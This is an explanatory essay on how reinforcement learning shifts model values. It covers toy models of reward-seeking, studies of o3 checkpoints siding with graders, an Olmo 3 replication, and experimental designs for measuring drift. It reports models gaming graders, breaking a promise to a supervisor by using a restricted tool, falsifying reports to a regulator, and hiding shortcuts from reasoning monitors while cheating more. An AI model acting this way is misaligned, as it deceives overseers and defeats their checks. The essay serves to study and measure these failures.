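change in log-odds of s = b × p × s(1 − s)

change in log-odds of l = d × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

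The constants a, b and d, which *Physics of RL* calls learnabilities, set how quickly each quantity changes. The first equation is the policy-gradient growth rule from earlier, with a success gap that can change during training. In the other two, each kind of rollout improves faster the more often the policy uses it.

Reward-seeking can outcompete the task-specific skill in a single environment if it starts with a higher success rate and spreads before the skill catches up, or if both start with the same success rate and reward-seeking improves faster. Otherwise, the task-specific skill improves first, the gap in success rates closes, and reward-seeking stays rare.

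More environments change this race if learning transfers between them. Reasoning about the grader on a coding task might make the model more likely to do so on a maths task too, while knowledge of a particular programming library helps only with code. In a simple example, reward-seeking always succeeds, task-specific skill starts at 50%, and a = d. Reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and task-specific skill doesn't transfer at all. Starting with reward-seeking in 1% of rollouts, the equations give the following shares by the time task-specific rollouts succeed 99% of the time:

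| Environments | 1 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reward-seeks | 1.1% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 31% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because, under the growth rule, a behaviour spreads slowly while it is rare and faster as it becomes common. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, it needs about 180 environments instead of 18 to reach half of the rollouts. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, in which the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A developer who sees little reward-seeking with 15 environments could therefore still get a very different result with 20.

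These calculations train the policy until the task-specific skill is nearly perfect, however many updates that takes. With fixed computing power, the general strategy of reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer as environments are added, because practice at each task-specific skill falls far more than practice at reward-seeking. Suppose there is enough computing power for 1,000 updates and reward-seeking transfers between environments at 20% strength. With ten environments, each task-specific skill gets 100 updates, while reward-seeking in each environment gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280. With 100 environments, the figures are 10 and 208.

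*Physics of RL* then drops the assumption that all environments are alike and simulates environments that differ in starting skill and learnability. The amount of transfer between two environments depends on how similar they are. Reward-seeking still increased with the variety of environments, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

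Those are large assumptions. The model also assumes that task-specific learning doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts succeed, which is unrealistic because an agent that thinks about its grader still needs to know how to code. According to *Physics of RL*, dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking win more easily. But one reader argued that context-specific motives may make the best strategy for each context easier to notice and learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training might mostly strengthen useful general skills.

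*Physics of RL* proposes to test the model by fine-tuning a language model to reason about rewards more often, then training it in one environment and later in many. The experimenter would measure the success gap and the transfer separately, and check whether less fine-tuning is enough when there are more environments. All of this applies whether a program or a learned judge assigns the reward. But if many environments share one learned judge, knowledge of that judge's preferences should transfer especially well, whereas the language model has less to reuse when each task has its own test program.

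### Whether o3 came to side with its grader

Counting transcripts that mention the grader misses some reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about the grader.

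Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well either. A capable model may detect the test and give the response it predicts the testers want. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred.

They therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if a certain fact were true. One set of documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model trained on the reverse. If C is the share of answers that use comprehensions instead of loops, then

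grader gap = C when the grader rewards comprehensions − C when the grader rewards loops

In both cases the other party prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 0.30. The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader and −1 for one that always followed the user. If the documents only made comprehensions more likely in general, both copies would use them more, and the gap would stay near zero.

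Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style in 14 evaluations, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend's strength varied between evaluations. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

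Even with this control, later checkpoints may have learned claims about graders more easily because they knew more about graders. Their gap would then grow even if they cared no more about satisfying the grader. Asking each copy what the grader rewards would help separate the two explanations, although a model can hide what it believes.

The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the work without it. The documents either described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

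| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 answers, which gives a sampling error of about ±7 points for the early gap and ±5 points for the late one. The increase is far too large for sampling error to explain. In log-odds, which account for the limits at 0% and 100%, the gap rises from 0.7 to 4.2. The gap also grew from small to large during training in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

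Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient whichever preferences they described. At the early checkpoint, training on either version lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below what it had been before. At the late checkpoint, training on the documents about a grader that rewards finishing left the rate nearly unchanged. Comparing the two copies accounts for a general shift like this, but neither percentage alone shows how the model normally behaves.

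*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes checks of the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had independently trained to exploit flaws in grading. The gpt-oss-120b version's gap on comprehensions was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 moved much less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

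The method therefore seems to detect large differences between models. The cause of the trend in o3 is less certain, because all the checkpoints come from one training run. The early and late checkpoints differ in how much training they had and in everything the model learned during it, including how to recognise graders. Without a second run from another seed, nobody can tell how much of the trend was random drift. The figures also don't describe the finished o3 model, since these checkpoints had no safety training.

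The training also doesn't isolate the effect of a learned judge. The synthetic documents describe graders used in RLVR, but Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader also includes reward models during training and monitors after release. Their test measures how the model responds to beliefs about such a grader. It could work equally well after a run with a learned judge, but the o3 result doesn't show how large the gap would be.

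### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect during the ARENA 9.0 course. The project used Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

This result is useful because the rewards are clearer than in the o3 run. The comparison covers the stage with automatic checks, and outsiders can obtain the models. vigji also published the code, documents, fine-tuned weights and all evaluation outputs, so others can check whether the test worked. But the two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the settings differ in several ways.

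The o3 checkpoints came from different points in a long capabilities-focused run, while vigji compared Olmo before and after a training stage. If reward-seeking appears only after a great deal of reinforcement learning, as the sudden transition in the toy model would suggest, the Olmo run may have ended too early. The variety of training problems could also matter, because training mostly on a few kinds of checkable problem puts less pressure on a model to develop a strategy that works across all of them.

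Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before its RLVR stage, and Sun and colleagues found with a smaller Olmo model that both can change a model's values. Because DPO came before RLVR, comparing Olmo 3 before and after RLVR doesn't test whether training on preferences makes a model side with its judge. The o3 run left out safety training, which might have made the model less willing to break promises for a reward.

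A test can also miss a small effect. With 300 answers for each belief, as in the promise test on o3, the difference between two checkpoints' gaps can have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The test would probably miss an increase from 5 points to 10, but an increase as large as o3's would be obvious. A null result would be more convincing if the same documents and tests produced a large gap in an Olmo model trained to exploit its graders. That would show that Olmo can learn beliefs about graders from documents and act on them.

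Another trait did change in a larger model of the same family. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares OLMo-3-32B-Think with version 3.1, which had the same base model and training data but about three more weeks of RLVR. Remarks that it might be in an evaluation appeared roughly twice as often in version 3.1's output. Training against automatic checks can therefore change how an Olmo model describes its situation, even though no check rewards such remarks.

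Noticing a test and trying to please the tester are separate traits. A model may reason that it is being evaluated and still ignore the evaluator's preferences or act against them. It may also follow what it believes a grader rewards without mentioning an evaluation. Longer RLVR could therefore increase one of these traits without changing the other. Applying the document test to the 3.0 and 3.1 models, with the initial model and the data held fixed, would show whether the two rose together.

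### What changes when the grader is a learned judge

A trait's advantage can be calculated the same way for any reward. A developer training against a learned judge can sort rollouts by whether they gamble, compare their average scores on the same prompts, and predict which way the gambling rate will move. But an advantage measured under automatic checks is weak evidence of the advantage under a judge. For example, cautious code might pass more tests while a judge scores bold code higher.

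Training on both kinds of reward can make their effects hard to separate. Suppose caution has an advantage of 0.10 on tasks with automatic checks and −0.10 on tasks scored by a judge, and the run has equal numbers of each. If rewards and updates are on the same scale and caution transfers fully between tasks, its overall rate will hardly change. If caution doesn't transfer, the policy will become more cautious on the first group and less cautious on the second. In either case, caution could look stable if the developer measures it only on a mixed set of prompts.

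When a model seeks reward, its measured values can depend on what it believes about its judge. The oracle judge in *Value dynamics* could lower the gambling rate only by selecting cautious answers that the policy already wrote. A reward-seeking policy might instead become cautious as soon as it learned that the judge had changed. Similarly, documents about a grader that rewards honesty reduced the late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking to 9%, even though no honest answers were rewarded.

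For such a policy, a low gambling rate in training would be poor evidence of a cautious disposition. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what graders reward in that setting. A developer who retrains the judge to penalise gambling might see the rate fall from 80% to 10%, then return to 80% on tasks where the model expects no judge or a different one. Selection differentials would describe the fall correctly but would not show that it depended on the judge's presence. To detect this, the developer would have to change the model's beliefs about the judge and measure the value again, using the same prompts and scoring method.

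## How to test whether a decomposition is right

Suppose a policy's gambling rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and a developer concludes that the judge's preferences caused most of the rise, optimisation pressure some of it and chance the rest. The Price equation can divide any change into parts that sum exactly to the total, so figures that add up are not evidence for this conclusion. To test it, the developer has to use it to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

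### From fitting the past to predicting an intervention

The weakest test is to fit the formula to past rounds. A good fit shows little, because agreement and transmission calculated from a round already reflect its outcome. But if spread times agreement missed most of the actual selection differentials, a straight line would poorly describe how the judge's scores relate to the value.

Forecasting rounds left out of the fitting shows whether a formula has fit noise. The developer should hold out the last rounds of each run rather than random ones, because almost any method can estimate a round from its neighbors. If the value was 0.60 in round 4 and 0.70 in round 6, the guess for round 5 will be about 0.65. A formula can also forecast later rounds well without capturing what causes the drift. The rule "the value rises by 0.05 per round" works well for a steady run, although it leaves out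 the judge and the pressure. A decomposition has to beat both that rule and the assumption of no change.

The simple trend will usually fail when the judge is new, so a harder test is to forecast a whole condition that was absent from the fitting data. *Value dynamics* did this for its one-round rule. The test exposes rules that hold in only one set-up. Suppose each 0.1 of agreement added 0.04 to the value per round with three judges. If a fourth judge adds twice as much at the same agreement, pressure and spread, something else about that judge affects the value.

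Such forecasts can be hard, as shown by a public contest that megasilverfist (2026) describes in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*. A research group fine-tuned a model to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies, measured the effect on the others, and invited outsiders to predict the results before publishing them. The best entry, Quine, had some predictive power, but not much: it scored 0.36, where the highest possible score was 0.85 and an uninformed guess would score within 0.05 of zero.

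The contest also had a dispute about scoring. Quine left 672 predictions blank, and the scoring program ignored them. megasilverfist had intended blanks to count as predictions of no change, which would have lowered Quine's score to 0.28 and its rank from first to fifth. Anyone testing a decomposition should settle the scoring rules before seeing the results.

A forecast for a new condition can still be correct when it relies on something that only accompanies the cause. The judge described earlier scores confident answers higher and gambling answers slightly lower, but most confident answers in the pool gamble. Selection by this judge therefore raised the share of gambling answers from 50% to 58%. One developer might conclude that the judge rewards gambling, and another that it rewards confidence. Both would correctly forecast a rise in gambling for any new policy with a similar mix of answers.

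The strongest test is to predict the effect of an intervention before making it. The developers could rewrite every candidate answer in the same confident tone before the judge sees it. The first developer would expect gambling to keep rising, while the second would expect it to fall, because the judge's penalty for gambling would be the only remaining influence on its preferences. With the weights from the earlier example, 1.4 for confident gambling answers and 1.8 for confident cautious ones, the share of gambling answers would drop from 50% to 44%.

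Interventions have refuted some plausible explanations, such as the idea that removing examples of a trait will remove the trait. Engels and Nanda had more success when a different model wrote the answers, but this affected negative emotion less than date confusion and blackmail. An explanation that passes this test for one trait may therefore not hold for another. *Value dynamics* also tests explanations with two interventions, but each was run only once.

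### Varying pressure, judge and seed together

A crossed design can show whether the effect of pressure depends on the judge. It trains policies with every combination of judge and pressure, and repeats each with several seeds. An experiment that varies only the pressure can't show this.

The developer has to vary the selection pressure without changing anything else. Keeping fewer answers per round increases the pressure, but it also increases random drift, because the policy is trained on a smaller sample. It is better to draw more candidates and keep the same number of answers. For example, keeping the best of 16 instead of the best of 2 raises the selection intensity from 0.56 to 1.77. With a KL penalty, a judge whose scores have twice the standard deviation applies twice the pressure at the same β, so the developer should rescale the judges' scores to the same standard deviation. Otherwise,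 some of the effect of pressure will look like an effect of the judge.

The following example is invented. Every policy starts with a gambling rate of 0.50, and the final rates of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 0.10. These are the mean final rates:

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| Judge B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
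| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judges' averages are each 0.175 away from the overall average, so the judge contributes a variance of 0.175² = 0.0306. The averages for low and high pressure are identical, so pressure alone contributes nothing. But each of the four means still differs from its judge's average by 0.125, so the interaction between judge and pressure contributes 0.125² = 0.0156. Seeds add 0.10² = 0.01.

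| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.0306 | 54% |
| Judge and pressure together | 0.0156 | 28% |
| Seeds | 0.0100 | 18% |
| Pressure alone | 0 | 0% |

High pressure moves the average policy by 0.30 and low pressure by only 0.05, so the last row doesn't prove that pressure is harmless. Pressure favours whatever the judge scores highly, so its effect is upwards with judge A and downwards with judge B, and the two cancel in the average. Reducing the pressure from high to low would remove five sixths of the average drift with either judge.

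The shares also depend on which conditions the developer chose, even though judge A behaves the same way in all of them. If the experiment had included only high pressure, the judge would account for 90% of the variance, and with only low pressure it would account for 20%. If the developer kept both pressures but replaced judge B with a judge C that mildly favours gambling, with mean final rates of 0.53 and 0.68, pressure alone would account for 46%, seeds for 46%, the judge for 6% and the interaction for 3%.

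The judge's share of 54% therefore holds only for these judges and pressures. vigji's result with Olmo 3 suggests that it may not hold for another model either. The mean rates for each combination are more useful than the shares, because another developer can compare them directly with a new run.

### Control runs

Even with a crossed design, some of the movement may come from fine-tuning itself. The usual control is to choose the training answers at random. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, used this as their reference condition. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on selections from about 300,000 ready-made answers. One method selected answers that the model predicted poorly (high loss), and another selected answers with high quality scores. Each selection contained the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models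 process. They define drift as the difference from the model trained on a random selection, which gave these results when each method selected 10% of the data:

| Selection | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |

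The two scoring methods led to similar task scores, but one made the model refuse harmful requests less often and the other made it refuse them more often. Without the random selection as a baseline, nobody could tell whether both methods had moved the refusal rate in the same direction by different amounts. The selections need the same number of tokens because a scorer that prefers long answers would otherwise supply more training text. Zeng and colleagues also compared against random selections with the same mix of topics, since choosing more coding examples could by itself change a model's style.

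Their results also suggest that drift increases with selection pressure. Overall drift was about twice as large when the methods selected 1% of the data as when they selected 25%. This fits the breeder's product well, because selection intensity for normally distributed scores also roughly doubles, from 1.27 at 25% to 2.67 at 1%.

The size of the overall drift is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues calculate it by dividing each behaviour's change by that behaviour's standard deviation between seeds and then combining the results. In the table, high-loss selection has an overall drift of 0.42, which by this definition would mean that no behaviour moved by as much as half a standard deviation. Either the published figures use a different scale, or the changes are no larger than the differences between seeds.

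In a closely related control, the developer runs the real judge and then shuffles its scores at random among the answers in each pool. If the loop only keeps the top two answers, this is the same as choosing two at random. But with GRPO or a KL-weighted update, shuffling preserves the sizes of the rewards, and therefore the optimisation pressure, while removing any systematic agreement with the value. If the gambling rate still rises by 0.10 on average, the update rule or the training text must have caused the rise.

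An oracle judge, which scores answers only on the value being studied, shows how far selection could move the policy. Suppose the policy gambles half the time and the oracle keeps the two most cautious of six answers. On average, about 6% of the kept answers will be gambles. If the updated policy still gambles 30% of the time, it has moved 20 of the 44 percentage points between its original rate and the rate in the kept answers. Transmission is therefore about 0.46, and an ordinary judge could hardly have moved the policy further in one round. If even the oracle has no effect, a run with an ordinary judge can't show whether that judge prefers gambling.

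The oracle has no effect when all the answers within each pool make the same choice. Restoring variety can also change the pools' average value, but it doesn't have to when the policy gambles in all its answers to half the prompts and in none of its answers to the rest. In that case, replacing three of the six answers in every pool with the opposite choice restores variety and keeps the overall average at 0.50. Random selection should then leave the value near 0.50, so any large movement would be due to the judge.

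### How many seeds are enough?

To detect a difference between two conditions, a developer needs about

runs per condition = 16 × (seed standard deviation / difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the runs themselves, the numbers for a difference of 0.1 are:

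| Seed standard deviation | Runs per condition | Total for two conditions | Smallest difference that three runs per condition would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 34 | about 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 286 | about 0.9 |

The last column also assumes an 80% chance of detection. Three runs per condition are common, but they can detect only large effects, and with a standard deviation of 0.3 they would miss almost every effect.

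A standard deviation of 0.3 across runs is quite possible in a judged loop. It would occur if half the runs finished near 0.2 and half near 0.8, as could happen when chance early in training decides each run's direction. Few runs would then finish close to the mean, so the mean would be a poor summary. A rise of 0.1 in the mean would correspond to 67% of runs finishing near 0.8 instead of 50%, and the developer should report those percentages directly.

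In a crossed design with two judges and two pressures, every run helps to estimate the average effects of both judge and pressure. With a seed standard deviation of 0.1, about 9 runs per combination are enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. Detecting an interaction of the same size, where the effect of pressure differs by 0.1 between the two judges, takes about 32 runs per combination, or roughly 130 in total. The interaction in the invented example would be much easier to detect, because pressure raises the rate by 0.25 with one judge and lowers it by 0.25 with the other.

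Using the same seeds in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed, if runs that share a seed still resemble one another at the end. Zeng and colleagues paired their runs this way, with three seeds, and counted a behaviour as changed if a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the observed differences, excluded zero. With only three differences, the usual 95% bootstrap interval runs from the smallest to the largest. It therefore excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign, which happens by chance a quarter of the time.

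### An evaluator outside the loop

None of these tests will work if the error in the measured value depends on the judge. For example, a developer who uses the same language model to train the policy and to measure the result may mistake the policy's skill at pleasing that model for a change in values.

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in mathematics and programming. It uses a single reward in each training run, then scores the same answers with several scorers to see how much the apparent gain depends on the scorer. The same comparison would work for values. If one evaluator reports a rise of 0.30 in risk-taking and another reports 0.10 for the same answers, their criteria for risk-taking differ, and new training runs won't resolve that difference. For simple gambles, a program can avoid the problem by counting the choices.

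The evaluator should also have no influence on the reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains that a monitor that works well early in training may miss cheating later if the developer penalises whatever it flags. The penalty favours forms of cheating that the monitor can't detect. A separate evaluator doesn't create this incentive, but it can still share the judge's blind spots if both come from the same base model.

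### Has the policy changed, or the judge?

Developers who rely on a judge supplied by another company face an additional problem, because the company may update the judge without telling them. A fall in scores could then mean that the policy has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell the difference in a chatbot that a company monitors continuously:

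1. Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have scored, called anchors.
2. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these anchors again.
3. The company compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the average gap at the start. The chatbot can't alter the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.
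4. If the anchors set off an alarm before the chatbot's own scores do, or within a fixed period afterwards, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If only the chatbot's scores set off an alarm, the verdict is that the chatbot has changed.

The alarm has to allow for repeated checking. Li uses a series of imaginary bets that the gap has moved, starting with a stake of 1, and raises the alarm if the stake grows a hundredfold. As long as the judge stays the same, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. Five rated qualities and two possible directions of change require ten series of bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. When Li instead repeated an ordinary significance test after every new score, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

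Li tested the method on two real changes of judge, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every five ordinary answers. On a collection of general chatbot answers, it detected a switch to a newer, more lenient judge model in all 60 runs. This case was partly easy because the monitor of the chatbot's quality reacts only to falling scores, so the method could not have attributed the change to the chatbot. Giving the judge stricter instructions was a harder test. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, but the chatbot had also got worse in half of those runs, so such a result doesn't show that the chatbot is unchanged.

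The method can be misleading when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 answers, it wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. The chatbot's scores had triggered their alarm long before the anchors provided enough evidence of this change.

In a judged loop, the anchors could be fixed pairs of answers, one gambling and one cautious, that the judge compares again after every round. If its preferences on these pairs stay the same while agreement in the pool falls, the fall is probably due to a change in the answers rather than in the judge.

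Steady results on old anchors don't guarantee that the judge still works on new answers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) stress in *PromptOps* that a fixed judge can come to agree less with people because the cases it sees have changed. They call this judge drift, whereas Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself. To detect both, a developer needs to keep the original anchors and have people label some of the current policy's answers every few rounds. Kleinkop and colleagues show that rewriting the judge's instructions can restore its accuracy, but doing so in the middle of an experiment would change one of the causes the experiment is meant to separate.

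### What a model writes and what it does

Even an independent evaluator can measure the wrong thing, particularly if it relies on what the model writes about its own behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

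Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. An evaluator that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout training, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. However, both were small runs outside Google's production models, and a single pair of runs can't show how much the effect varies by seed.

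A model's reasoning can also stop matching its behaviour without training directly penalising what the reasoning says. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on tasks they could solve by cheating. With a KL penalty, the models learned to cheat but wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt. One possible explanation is that the KL penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's, while the reward for cheating was large enough to change the solution.

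This could distort a crossed experiment that uses the KL penalty to control the pressure. If the developer measured honesty from the models' reasoning, a stronger penalty could make the models look more honest even if they cheated just as often. The developer should therefore measure the value from actions, such as which gamble the policy takes or whether its code contains a security flaw, and measure its explanations separately.
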